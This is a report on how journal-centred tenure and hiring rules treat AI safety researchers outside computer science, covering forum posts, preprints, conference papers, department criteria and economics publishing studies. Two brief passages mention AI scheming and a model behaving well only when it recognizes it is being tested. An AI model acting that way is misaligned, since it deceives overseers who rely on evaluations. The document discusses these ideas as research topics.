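# Journal requirements and the careers of AI safety researchers outside computer science

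## What counts as a publication, and to whom

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Much of it is technical, but philosophers, lawyers, economists, political scientists and psychologists also work on the conceptual, legal and social questions it raises. When these researchers hold university posts, their universities and funders judge them mainly on articles in peer-reviewed journals, which publish a paper only after experts have assessed it. Much of the field's discussion, however, takes place in conference papers, online manuscripts and forum posts. This mismatch is a practical difficulty that computer scientists largely avoid. The common complaint that only journal articles count is true in some places and only partly true in others, depending a good deal on who is judging the work.

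### The disciplines involved

The annual AIES conference brings together people from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy, according to its call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026).

Philosophers in AI safety mostly work on the field's concepts. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit with a fellowship for philosophers, calls those concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and names Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who helped develop the field. Bostrom is known for the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. He popularized it in a 2003 philosophy paper, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a magazine article on how safety researchers publish.

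Lawyers and political scientists ask which rules could bind AI developers and who would enforce them. Ruth Elisabeth Appel's *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation* is a recent paper on such a question. Economists study what AI does to markets and jobs, the subject of *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, by Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty. Both papers are listed in dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a bibliography of argued papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Law faculties and economics departments do not ordinarily look to a machine learning conference for their candidates' best work.

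Psychologists know from experience how researchers misread the minds they study. Transformer describes a paper on "scheming", an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers do not share. The paper warns that studies of scheming could repeat the failures of the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. It notes that most people who report scheming belong to one tight-knit community that already expects very powerful AI soon, and that such a community is prone to over-interpret what it sees.

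### One paper, four forms

Imagine a philosopher three years into a tenure-track post at an American university. *Tenure*, a short statement by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), describes tenure as an indefinite appointment that the university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a programme. According to the AAUP, most institutions grant tenure only after an extensive review and a long probationary period, which she has not yet completed.

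A researcher has written a paper arguing that good behaviour in a safety test is weak evidence of good behaviour after release, since a system able to recognize the test would have a reason to behave well whatever its aims. She could put it out as a forum post, a preprint, a conference paper or a journal article. The argument would be much the same each time, but normally only the conference paper and the journal article would be peer reviewed. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the editorial staff. Journals in the humanities and social sciences work on the same principle.

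A **forum post** is the quickest route. LessWrong is a community site where many researchers discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site to which outsiders can submit directly. *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the forum's notice confirming a submission, says that the public can read and comment on the post on LessWrong at once, and that a decision about the Alignment Forum follows within three days. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of the forum's guide for newcomers, says that about 50 to 100 members can post without review, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough to become one.

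The same guide presents "distributed rating of quality" as the forum's version of peer review. In practice, whoever is interested votes and comments after publication. A good post may get closer scrutiny in a week than a journal would give it, or it may get none. The readers most likely to give the philosopher credit work at AI companies, safety nonprofits and a few university centres, because the Forum draws its members from there. A tenure committee in philosophy has no obvious way to weigh a vote count. The association may even hurt her. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal quoted in Transformer, has written that some claims on LessWrong make established academics think its users are confident and ignorant.

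A **preprint** is a full paper that its author posts publicly before peer review, or without it. Moderators first check only that it is scholarship on a suitable subject. PhilArchive accepts books, articles and dissertations in all areas of academic philosophy "so long as they are of professional quality" (PhilArchive, *Frequently Asked Questions*). PhilSci-Archive, a smaller archive for the philosophy of science, tells authors to allow up to two business days for processing and disclaims any responsibility for a paper's accuracy or quality (PhilSci-Archive, *Archive Policy*). Social scientists can use SocArXiv, which aims to moderate papers within three days (SocArXiv, *Moderation Policy*), and lawyers and economists commonly use SSRN.

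AI researchers read arXiv more than any other archive, but it is harder for her to post there. Jones (2026) reported that since 21 January 2026 a first-time author has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Before that, an email address at a reputable institution was enough. The computer science category also declines position papers, which argue for a view, until a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. Her paper contains an argument and no experiment, so it might well fall under that rule. She would then be unable to post the preprint before acceptance, as intended.

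A hiring committee can read a preprint, but it hasn't been peer reviewed, and evaluators outside computing tend to treat it as work in progress. In machine learning, researchers often reach most of their readers through preprints. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand.

**Conference paper.** Two conferences would suit her. AIES asks for at most ten pages, and its reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. It set a 21 May deadline for its 2026 meeting in mid-October and promised decisions on 16 July. ICML has a separate track for position papers. Its reviewers judge whether a paper makes a compelling case that deserves more exposure, whether or not they agree with it, and each paper must include a section that answers credible opposing views. This should suit a philosopher,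 although her title would have to begin with the word "Position". ICML's 2026 timetable ran from submission on 28 January to a decision on 30 April, which is quick by academic standards but slow by those of some safety researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

Computer science departments know how much an ICML paper is worth, but a philosophy department may not. Publishing at a conference can also prevent a researcher from publishing the same work in a journal. Conference proceedings are usually archival, meaning that they contain the permanent version of record, and a journal may refuse a paper that already has one. AIES addresses this problem by letting authors publish a one-page abstract instead of the full text, which leaves a journal free to take the paper.

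**Journal article.** An editor reads the paper first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which academics call a desk rejection. If the editor sends it out, referees report on it, and a common answer is "revise and resubmit", which invites her to change the paper but does not promise acceptance. A journal article is generally the slowest of the four forms, but her department, her dean and a grant panel will all recognize it without explanation. AI safety researchers may never see it unless she also posts it somewhere they look. Alignment has had no journal of its own to bring these readers together, although a group of researchers has announced one.

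### Why computer scientists get credit for conference papers

In computing, the leading conferences are the main place to publish, as journals are in most other fields. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, guidance from the Computing Research Association, call conferences with rigorous peer review the field's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals", and note that they often accept fewer than 20% of submissions. The association's 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, attributed the preference to faster publication of experimental work, the chance to present it to peers, and the four or five reviews each paper received, compared with two or three at a journal. In most other disciplines, researchers use conferences to try out drafts. Organizers often choose talks from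 abstracts and may publish nothing afterwards, so a committee can learn little about the finished work from a talk. The memo also conceded that conference papers suffer from tight page limits and little time for polishing. These weaknesses matter more for a paper whose whole contribution is a long argument than for one that reports a faster algorithm, so philosophers have some reason beyond custom to prefer journals.

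### Hiring, promotion and funding

Evaluators use publication records for several purposes, and the same paper can help with one and do nothing for another. A hiring committee compares many candidates, often in specialities that none of its members share. It does much of its early sorting from the list of publications, because reading a journal's name is faster than reading a paper. A forum post is unlikely to help a candidate at that stage, however good it is.

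Promotion, including tenure, concerns one person whom the department already knows. The committee has more time and usually asks outside experts for letters. The 1999 memo treats these letters as the primary direct evidence of a researcher's impact, and publication as useful but indirect evidence. In principle, this gives unusual work a better hearing. But the memo also criticizes some universities for refusing letters from writers without an academic affiliation. That rule would hurt an AI safety researcher more than most, since many of the people best able to judge the work are at companies and nonprofits. In computing, Amato and colleagues similarly describe researchers in industrial and government laboratories as potentially "uniquely qualified reviewers".

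Funding is the most mixed of the three. Public grant panels consist largely of academics, who apply their disciplines' standards. Many countries and universities also practise research assessment, which grades or counts research outputs, often to distribute money. Some national systems award points by type of publication. A department whose income depends on such a count has reason to consider it when hiring.

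AI safety, however, has another source of money. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research and that most organizations in the field turn to private donors. The largest donor it discusses is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. According to Transformer, young researchers in this system can train, find funding and publish their own work without going through a university. The philosopher's forum post might therefore help her win a grant from a donor without helping her tenure case.

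### Written rules and committee habits

These cases depend partly on written rules, such as a department's tenure guidelines, a funder's eligibility conditions, or a national system's list of accepted outputs. The rest depends on committee members' habitual idea of a strong record, which they usually base on their own.

Computer science has spent decades trying to change both written tenure criteria and how committees evaluate candidates, and it shows how far apart the two can be. The *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* at Swarthmore, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, recognize conferences as typically the premier venue for research in the field. The department also sends the guidance by Amato and colleagues to the college's Committee on Tenure and Promotion with each candidate's file to explain how to evaluate conference papers, presumably because it does not trust its own guidelines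 to do that alone. At the University of Alaska Fairbanks, the computer scientists' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* quotes the 1999 memo's warning against relying on journal publications alone and proposes written criteria that would take account of it.

A philosopher who works on AI safety is worse placed than either group, because she cannot expect her committee to apply a statement from a national association of computing researchers to her case. If her department's guidelines require only "high-quality publications", a conference paper is allowed, but the committee will decide how much it counts according to habit. Committees can also be more generous than their rules. One that formally counts only articles may still read a widely discussed preprint and be impressed.

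Anyone can look up a written rule, but to learn a committee's habits one has to ask people who have served on it, or study whom it hired and promoted and what those people had published. A policy of welcoming "all forms of scholarship" is therefore rather poor evidence of what a university's committees reward, though it is good evidence of what the university permits.

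## Hiring and tenure in philosophy

Several American philosophy departments post their tenure criteria online. Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis (APDA), a project that follows philosophy PhDs into their jobs, asks those who found permanent posts how much they had published by then, which gives a rough picture of the records of the people whom committees chose. Neither the criteria nor the survey covers AI safety researchers separately, so any conclusions about them are inferred from philosophers in general.

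### What philosophers had published when they found a post

Travis LaCroix's *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market* (April 2026) gives the publication figures from APDA's 2025 survey. LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, co-directs the project. Respondents had a median of one publication and a mean of 2.01 when they finished their doctorates (n = 296). Those who reported a permanent academic post had a median of four publications and a mean of 5.45 by the time they got it (n = 255). The mean is well above the median because a few respondents reported between 10 and 50 publications. The median number of books when they got the post was zero.

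People who ended up in permanent posts had already published more by graduation than the others. They had a mean of 2.62 publications and a median of 2, compared with 1.48 and 1 for those in temporary academic jobs, and 0.78 and 0 for those who had left academia. LaCroix notes that graduates who do not find a permanent post at once have tended to roughly double their publications before they find one. The median of four therefore combines people who went straight into a permanent post with people who spent years in temporary ones, and partly reflects how long they waited. LaCroix does not treat it as an entry requirement, and concludes that the number of publications at graduation is a better predictor of how quickly someone finds a permanent post than of whether they find one.

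The survey does not support many philosophers' belief that publication expectations keep rising. Among people who graduated between 2014 and 2025, the mean number of publications at graduation moved between roughly two and four, with no significant trend. This is better evidence of what graduates have published than of what hiring committees want. The number of publications at hiring would be a better test, but those data are misleading because recent graduates who already hold permanent posts must have found them quickly, so their counts look low. Correcting for this would require the year in which each person got the post, which APDA did not ask for. One reader pointed out in the comments that the standard would also have become harder to meet if successful candidates now reached the same number in fewer years. A count of papers would also miss a shift towards more selective journals.

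APDA's survey question asked for the approximate number of "peer-reviewed or invited publications (articles, chapters, or equivalent works)", leaving out book reviews, commentaries and short pieces. An invited chapter counts the same as an article in the discipline's most selective journal. A philosopher with a paper at ICML, the machine learning conference, could reasonably have included it as an equivalent work, though a forum post would not qualify. The survey shows that people who found permanent posts had usually published several works in conventional academic formats, but it cannot show whether only journal articles count in hiring, because the answers do not separate the types of publication.

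The survey answers are also self-reported, sometimes about events ten years earlier, and come from a small part of the profession. Carolyn Dicey Jennings, in *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, counted 6,314 graduates from 2014 to 2024 in APDA's database, 40% of whom had permanent academic jobs. That is about 2,500 people, roughly ten times the number who reported in the survey what they had published by their first permanent post. The published figures combine all countries, although two readers commented that expectations seem to differ between Britain and the United States.

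LaCroix found that the average number of articles students had published by graduation also varied by doctoral programme, from less than one to seven. The programmes with the best placement records typically averaged between one and three. He suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that students from famous departments can rely on reputation and contacts, while others compensate by publishing more. If he is right, a year spent writing for the Alignment Forum harms the job prospects of students at famous departments less than those of other students.

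### Quality against number

Written hiring criteria give little guidance on how many publications a candidate needs. Ohio State University's *Department of Philosophy Appointments, Promotion, and Tenure Document* lists a doctorate and "evidence of potential for scholarly productivity" among its criteria for a new assistant professor, but sets no number. In the comments on LaCroix's post, an anonymous philosopher at a research university said that their department looks for one or two publications as proof that a candidate can publish, and that after this "it's all about the quality of the ideas". Brian Weatherson, who has hired for tenure-track posts, largely agreed. He had been happy to hire people who had not finished their dissertations and had published nothing, but he would worry about someone who had spent two or three years as a postdoc without publishing. His rough standard is a paper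 every year or two, starting five years after the person began graduate school, and beyond that he thinks quality completely outweighs quantity.

LaCroix replied that his figures fit this picture fairly well, since people who eventually got permanent posts had a median of two publications at graduation. But he noted that the median was four at the time of hiring, and allowed that two or three more papers might help decide between candidates who had met the initial threshold. Another commenter objected that his post never demonstrated the "more is better" signal it described. The objection seems fair, because we would expect a difference between group averages whether every extra paper helped or only the first one or two did.

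Averages can also mislead in the other direction, as Kenny Easwaran showed in the same discussion with invented numbers. In his example, ten graduates of a prestigious programme publish two articles each and find jobs, while five publish one each and do not. At a less prestigious programme, five graduates publish five articles each and find jobs, while ten publish four each and do not. Within each programme, the graduates with more articles got the jobs. Yet across both programmes, the fifteen successful candidates and the fifteen unsuccessful ones each published an average of three articles. Deciding between the two accounts would require comparing individuals from similar programmes, which cannot be done with the published figures.

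Committees partly judge quality by the journal, which is another problem for the claim that quality decides. Dan Korman (2022), in *Advice for the Philosophy Job Market*, tells candidates that a published writing sample may get a more charitable reading because it carries the profession's "stamp of approval", and that one from a weak journal may count against them. The anonymous philosopher conceded that prestige may affect the department's judgements despite its efforts. So a candidate cannot simply compete on ideas without publishing in journals.

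How closely anyone reads an unpublished paper also depends on the type of search. Weatherson observed that an open search can draw more than 500 applications, and that the committee will then almost inevitably filter them by something like whether the candidate has any publications. In a search for a particular speciality, the committee can first identify the candidates who really work in the area and then read their papers. This might favour philosophers of AI. *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026), a keyword analysis of advertisements on PhilJobs, the discipline's main English-language job site, found that the share mentioning AI or related terms rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. It estimates the uncertainty in any one year at 10 to 15%, which is too small to explain the rise. Many of these posts presumably have little to do with AI safety, and a mention of AI does not show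 how the committee will treat a conference paper. But a committee hiring in this area is more likely to include someone who knows what ICML is.

Weatherson added that a student of cognitive science with no publications, not even joint ones, would have a much harder time than an ethicist with none. Some philosophers who work on AI safety are closer to ethics and others to cognitive science. Those who write about how to interpret a model's behaviour are in the second group, and might face the stricter expectation to publish.

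In his advice on application documents, Korman says that unfinished papers and papers under review belong in a separate section of the CV, because listing them under "Publications" is like listing jobs one has applied for under "Employment". A preprint that no journal has accepted would go there too. He recommends a single-authored writing sample of about 5,000 to 8,000 words, since readers of a co-authored paper may wonder which impressive parts the candidate wrote. He thinks this is the wrong way to look at joint work and that the profession is slowly learning this. For now, a machine learning paper with five authors makes a poor writing sample, but a long forum post might make a decent one if it were rewritten as a paper and cut to that length.

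### Arizona State's tenure criteria

Arizona State University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines for Philosophy* (2024) are fairly favourable to someone who works on AI. The philosophers there emphasize practical and applied work, expect scholars to regularly use other disciplines, and mention AI research among the areas now closely connected with philosophy of mind. A candidate for tenure must show excellence in research and teaching, and satisfactory service.

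The central criterion for research is the quality of the candidate's publications. The committee considers how original and significant the project is, how selective and well regarded the venue is, whether the venue uses referees, and what impact the work has had nationally and internationally. Two of these four factors concern the venue, so a strong argument starts at a disadvantage if it appears in an unrefereed one. The committee also gives significant weight to the opinions of outside referees.

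The department puts quality first and sets no required number of publications, but it says candidates "would be well advised to aim for at least six". Some of these should be in highly regarded, peer-reviewed journals in the candidate's own field, while the rest can vary. The committee judges a chapter in an edited book on the work itself, the importance of the volume, whether the chapter was refereed and, if the editors invited it, what the invitation implies about the author's standing. An entry in a reference work such as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* may in some cases equal a journal article. The committee holds articles that appear only electronically to the same standards as printed ones. Those standards include refereeing and selectivity, so the policy helps researchers who publish in online journals but hardly helps those who write forum posts.

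An accepted paper counts once it is "forthcoming", which the department defines as having nothing left for the author to do except copyediting and proofs. A revise and resubmit does not qualify. College and university committees strongly prefer to see page proofs, but the department lets candidates submit a letter of final acceptance instead, since a manuscript can wait more than a year for publication.

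Work still under review counts as evidence of a "sustained research trajectory", which a committee deciding on a permanent appointment has reason to care about, but it does not count towards the six. Conference talks have a similar standing. The department expects candidates to present their work locally and nationally, and asks them to state which contributions were refereed. It counts conference appearances under research, as evidence of recognition in the field, but advises candidates to spend their energy on scholarly production. This guidance suits ordinary philosophy conferences but makes no provision for those with refereed, archival proceedings.

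### Other departments

Other departments ask for similar numbers of publications but differ more over which kinds count. A reasonable comparison includes Saint Louis University's *Rank and Tenure Procedures and Criteria* (2026), Creighton University's *Scholarly Standards for Tenure and Promotion, Department of Philosophy* (2016), Wesleyan University's *The Philosophy Department's Tenure Expectations* (2012) and the University of North Texas' *Guidelines for Tenure and Promotion*, though five documents are not a representative sample of the discipline.

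| Department | Usual record for tenure | Peer review | Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State University | At least six publications advised | Some in highly regarded peer-reviewed journals | Talks expected; no mention of published proceedings |
| Saint Louis University | Equivalent of 5–7 articles, or a monograph of at least five chapters | Articles peer-reviewed | Talks may weigh less than publications |
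| Creighton University | Five articles; a book also counts heavily | Three or more of the five | Talks show continuing activity |
| Wesleyan University | 5–7 articles, or an accepted book and 1–2 articles | Some articles in peer-reviewed journals or collections | No mention |
| University of North Texas | Eight articles or chapters, or a substantial book and two articles or chapters | All eight, of which at least four journal articles | Proceedings cannot replace publications |

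These numbers mostly cover work done after hiring. Saint Louis University counts articles published or forthcoming since the probationary period began, and the University of North Texas requires all the scholarly activity to take place during the candidate's employment there. Someone who had four papers when she got the job may need another five to eight to keep it. A new professor at Saint Louis can get credit for up to three years of earlier faculty work at a comparable institution if the dean and provost agree in writing. Years at an AI safety nonprofit would probably not qualify, since a nonprofit is not obviously a comparable institution and its researchers are not faculty.

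Some departments have put in writing how they weigh the quality of a tenure candidate's papers against their number. Wesleyan University puts philosophical significance first, then describes five to seven articles as a typical successful case. Saint Louis University explains the trade-off in the most detail. It would turn down a candidate with six or more articles of insufficient quality, and would recommend one with fewer than five only if they were of the highest quality and had "unusually significant influence on the field". A philosopher whose two papers changed how people think about AI risk could appeal to that exception, but she would need outside referees willing to call AI safety part of the field. The same issue arises at Wesleyan, where the philosophers decide, with expert advice, whether work is philosophically significant. Saint Louis also makes some allowance for slow journals.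 At the third-year review, it expects most candidates to have only a few papers accepted, perhaps one or two, provided that others are on their way.

Almost all departments treat proceedings papers differently from one another. North Texas does not accept them as substitutes for publications. At the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, articles and books are the primary evidence of scholarly accomplishment, but papers printed in conference proceedings may enhance the record under its *Promotion Statement*. Creighton University asks for five articles "in scholarly publications". A refereed paper in published proceedings would seem to qualify, although the department may well not have had machine learning conferences in mind when it chose that wording. The same paper could therefore count as a full article at Creighton but not count towards the required number at North Texas.

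The University of North Texas is the best counterexample to the claim that only journal articles count, at least on a first reading. Its department of philosophy and religion recognizes accomplishments including web pages, audio and video productions and "other new media". Its other policies might also help AI safety researchers. It gives interdisciplinary work the same weight as work within philosophy or religious studies, usually gives full credit for co-authored publications, and lets a peer-reviewed external grant replace one or two publications, up to a total of two.

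The conditions that follow limit this openness considerably. Digital scholarship, new media and public-facing work must have gone through peer review or a jury before the department sends the file to outside evaluators, and the committee and chair then decide how many publications each item is worth. At least four of the eight required pieces must be journal articles unless the candidate has a substantial book. The department is therefore open about medium and subject but fairly conventional about review. The case still refutes the strict claim, since a candidate there could in principle get tenure with half of her publications outside journals, but it doesn't support the idea that she could get tenure by posting on the web.

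Some philosophers have tried to get work outside journals credited as public philosophy. In its *APA Statement on Valuing Public Philosophy* (2017), the American Philosophical Association values work for audiences outside the discipline, in traditional and non-traditional media. As quoted in Daily Nous' *How Should Departments Credit Faculty for Public Philosophy?*, the association also encourages institutions to develop standards for rewarding this work in promotion and tenure decisions. A draft for the philosophy department at the University of California, Riverside, *How to Count Public Philosophy in Faculty Evaluation Files* (2021), was meant to provide such standards. According to Daily Nous' *Concerns about Institutional Credit for Public Philosophy*, more and more departments give credit for public philosophy, usually as service and sometimes as research or teaching. At Saint Louis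 University, the weight given to publications that apply philosophy creatively to public discourse depends on their impact.

Much of this probably doesn't help a candidate who writes forum posts about AI alignment. Such posts are usually written for specialists and assume knowledge that the general public lacks, so they are closer to unrefereed research papers than to newspaper columns. If she lists them as public philosophy, she will probably get credit for service, the part of her case where she needs it least.

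### A mixed record under two sets of rules

Suppose a philosopher comes up for tenure with two articles in good philosophy journals, three peer-reviewed computer science conference papers published in full in the proceedings, and ten forum posts. She wrote all of them in her current job. A computer science department might consider this a respectable record, though with more philosophy than usual.

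The University of North Texas guidelines leave little to interpretation. The two articles count. The three conference papers can strengthen her file but cannot substitute for publications, so she has two of the eight pieces she needs and two of the four that must be journal articles. Whether the forum posts count depends on what "peer-reviewed and/or juried" means. She could argue that the votes and comments on the Alignment Forum amount to review, but a committee would more likely hold that review requires appointed experts and a decision, which the forum's voting lacks. On that reading, the ten posts would not count. If she also had peer-reviewed external grants worth the maximum of two publications, she would have four of the eight, though whether a private donor's assessment of a proposal amounts to peer review is also open to interpretation. Even then she would need four more pieces,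 at least two of them in journals.

Arizona State's guidelines give her more room to argue. Her two articles plainly count, and they probably meet the preference for some work in highly regarded journals. It is unclear whether her conference papers count, because the text supports two readings. On a generous reading, they are publications in refereed and selective venues, which the committee is supposed to look for, and she has five of the advised six publications. On a strict reading, they are conference contributions, which show only that she is an active scholar, and she has two. Much would depend on whether the outside referees knew that ICML rejects most submissions, and whether they thought the papers were philosophy.

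Co-authorship could cancel the benefit of even the generous interpretation. Arizona State gives credit in proportion to the candidate's contribution, and machine learning papers usually have several authors. If she did a third of the work on each of the three papers, a literal calculation would count them as one paper, bringing her total to three. A committee is unlikely to apply the rule so mechanically, but a sceptical member could. North Texas typically gives co-authors full credit, but it does not count these papers at all.

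The forum posts have no obvious place in Arizona State's list of publications. She might cite them as evidence of impact if researchers elsewhere had taken up the ideas, or as public outreach, which the department counts as service to the profession. They would help her more as drafts of journal articles. If she had turned two of the ten into submissions in her third or fourth year, they would at least count as work under review by the time of the decision, and an acceptance would count in full under both documents. The conference papers are harder to reuse this way because they are already archival. Arizona State advises candidates to consult its Personnel Committee about venues and types of publication, and a philosopher invited to join a machine learning paper would be wise to do so before she writes it.

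## Hiring and tenure in economics, political science and psychology

Most of the philosophy departments described above let tenured faculty and outside referees decide which journals are good. In leading American economics departments, five journals matter far more than all the others. Political scientists can build their record around articles or a book, while psychologists mainly publish articles that report experiments and other empirical studies. The same paper on AI risk may therefore help a researcher much more in one of these fields than in another.

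### Five journals in economics

The journals economists call the top five are *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. They take papers from all parts of economics. Their acceptance rate fell from 15% in 1980 to 6% in 2012, according to figures quoted in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (Heckman and Moktan, 2018), the most direct study of how these journals affect tenure. James Heckman edits one of the five, so the study's criticism comes from an insider.

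Heckman and Moktan followed the economists hired to tenure-track posts by the 35 highest-ranked American departments between 1996 and 2010. (The estimates below come from their working paper. The American Economic Association's summary of the later journal version, *The tyranny of the top five* (2020), gives the period as 1996 to 2008.) They took names from archived department websites, career histories from CVs and other public sources, and publications and citations from the Scopus database. They sorted journals into four groups: the top five, the two best journals in each of nine fields such as labour economics or finance, the next three in each field, and the best general journals outside the top five.

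The main question was whether an economist got tenure by the end of her first "spell", an unbroken period of untenured employment at one department. Heckman and Moktan (2019) write out the model in their *Text-Appendix for Publishing and Promotion in Economics*. It is a logistic regression, which in simplified notation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + Σ b(j, n) + controls

Here p is the probability of tenure, and b(j, n) is what the n-th article in journal group j adds, for n = 1, 2 or 3. The controls include the total number of publications, citations to them, gender, the number of co-authors, the quality of the economist's graduate school and the department that employed her. The model therefore compares economists with similar publication and citation counts who published in different journals.

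An economist with one top-five article and none in the other three groups of journals had a predicted probability of tenure of 0.29. The probability was 0.43 with two top-five articles and 0.63 with three or more. The highest probability for any other group was 0.24, for two articles in the leading field journals. Between 26% and 31% of the economists got tenure in their first tenure-track job, depending on the department's rank, so one top-five article gave roughly an average chance and two articles in the leading field journals gave slightly less.

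Heckman and Moktan also estimated how quickly economists got tenure. Those with one top-five article received tenure at a 90% higher rate than those who had published equally often outside the top five. The rate was 260% higher with two articles and 370% higher with three. The rate here is the chance of getting tenure at a given moment among those who do not have it yet, so these percentages are not increases in the overall probability of tenure. Three articles in field journals raised the rate by no more than 30%, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

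Heckman and Moktan examined whether top-five articles help economists get tenure simply because those articles are better. They took economists who had at least three journal articles and whose first spell had ended by 2008, and divided them into quarters by their articles' average citations through 2018. Economists in the most-cited quarter who had no top-five article got tenure about as often as, or less often than, those in the least-cited quarter who had one. Those in the least-cited quarter who had two or three did far better. The comparison does not adjust for differences between departments because the sample was too small.

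Young economists also seem to believe that publishing in the top five journals helps a candidate, apart from the quality of the articles. *The Tyranny of the Top Five Journals*, a summary from INET, which funded the study, describes a survey that asked junior faculty to compare two imaginary candidates with the same number and quality of articles, only one of whom had published in the top five. If only quality mattered, each candidate would have a 0.5 probability of being chosen. Respondents at the ten highest-ranked departments gave the top-five candidate an average probability of 0.89, and those at departments ranked 31 to 40 gave 0.93.

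These findings are observational. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and a committee that reads the papers may notice merits that citation counts don't reflect. Economists who can place three articles in these journals may also be stronger in ways that no control captures. But quality could explain the whole pattern only if it were almost unrelated to citations, and the effect is large enough that a good part of it is probably due to the journals' names.

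The evidence is also limited to 35 research departments, and top-five journals matter less at the lower-ranked ones. An economist with one top-five article had a predicted probability of tenure of 0.22 in the ten highest-ranked departments and 0.39 in those ranked 21 to 35, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal chances. At departments ranked 16 to 25, the gap between tenured economists and those who left without tenure was larger for articles in leading field journals than for top-five articles. An economist of AI at a less famous university can probably do well by publishing in a good field journal.

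### Working papers and *The A.I. Dilemma*

Economists circulate complete drafts as working papers, in numbered series run by research institutes such as the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Working papers are preprints, and economists cite them, teach them and argue about them for years before these journals publish the final versions. For example, Heckman (2017) presented early results from his study with Moktan, under the title *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, at the American Economic Association's annual meeting on 7 January 2017. The full working paper followed in 2018 and the article in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in June 2020, almost three and a half years after the talk.

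Heckman and Moktan note that established economists at highly ranked departments increasingly post papers in well-known working-paper series without publishing them in top-five or field journals. These papers attract many citations, but a committee that counts top-five articles gives no credit for them. Heckman and Moktan would like departments to read candidates' published and unpublished papers closely instead of counting placements. Until departments do, junior economists, who need the credit most, can't rely on working papers alone.

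One paper on AI risk shows the usual route. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In the simple model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and humanity faces a constant risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption per person is c = c₀e^(gT) and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximize e^(−δT)u(c), where u is the utility of consumption and being dead has a utility of zero. The best stopping point satisfies

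u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. In the standard cases he considers, it rises as people get richer, because life is then worth more and an extra dollar adds less to it. If growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1%, the right side is 10. If utility is also the logarithm of consumption, society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is below 6, and society should not run the AI at all. With a more cautious utility function, a 1% risk justifies running the AI for only 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up both risk values and offers the model to show what the decision depends on.

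While AI researchers discuss the danger in very different terms, Jones analyzes it with utility functions and estimates of the value of life that any macroeconomist knows. These familiar tools must have made the paper easier for an economics journal to review.

Chad Jones lectured on the paper in an online series on 26 May 2023 (Princeton BCF, *Chad Jones on The A.I. Dilemma*, 2023). He labelled a 12 September draft version 0.7 and asked for comments. In the NBER version, which appeared in November, he thanked audiences at Oxford, Stanford, the Minneapolis Fed and several other places. On 21 April 2024, Tom Houlden summarized the paper and extended its analysis in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a forum post for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The article came out in December 2024, in that year's last issue of *American Economic Review: Insights*.

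The journal issue appeared about eighteen months after the lecture, and by then economists and at least some AI safety researchers had long been able to read the argument. In August 2025, Houlden added a note to the forum post saying that an error in his code had affected the results on when to pause AI development, and linked to new code. With informal publication, no referee had caught the error beforehand, but he could correct it publicly without asking an editor.

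The American Economic Association publishes both *American Economic Review: Insights* and the *American Economic Review*, but only the latter is one of the top five journals. This hardly matters to Jones, who holds an endowed chair, but it might matter a lot to an untenured economist. Heckman and Moktan's data cannot show how committees value *Insights*, because it only began publishing in 2019.

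A machine learning conference paper would probably help an economist's career even less. None of Heckman and Moktan's four groups includes conference proceedings, and a department that discounts good field journals is unlikely to make an exception for ICML. An economist with a paper on AI and jobs would usually do better to post it as a working paper, present it at a venue without archival proceedings, and keep the full text for a journal.

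### Articles and books in political science

The most detailed surveys of tenure in political science are now old. Rothgeb and Burger (2009), in *Tenure Standards in Political Science Departments*, reported a postal survey of American department chairs. They wrote to 1,229 chairs in 2008 and received 393 answers, a response rate of 32%. Inside Higher Ed broke down the results by the highest degree that each institution offered:

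| Chairs reporting that | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is the most important factor | 6% | 21% | 76% |
| Superior research makes up for mediocre teaching | 17% | 34% | 55% |
| The department requires outside letters | 39% | 51% | 84% |
| The department denied someone tenure in the past five years | 15% | 26% | 45% |
| Higher authorities reversed a tenure decision in the past five years | 14% | 17% | 30% |

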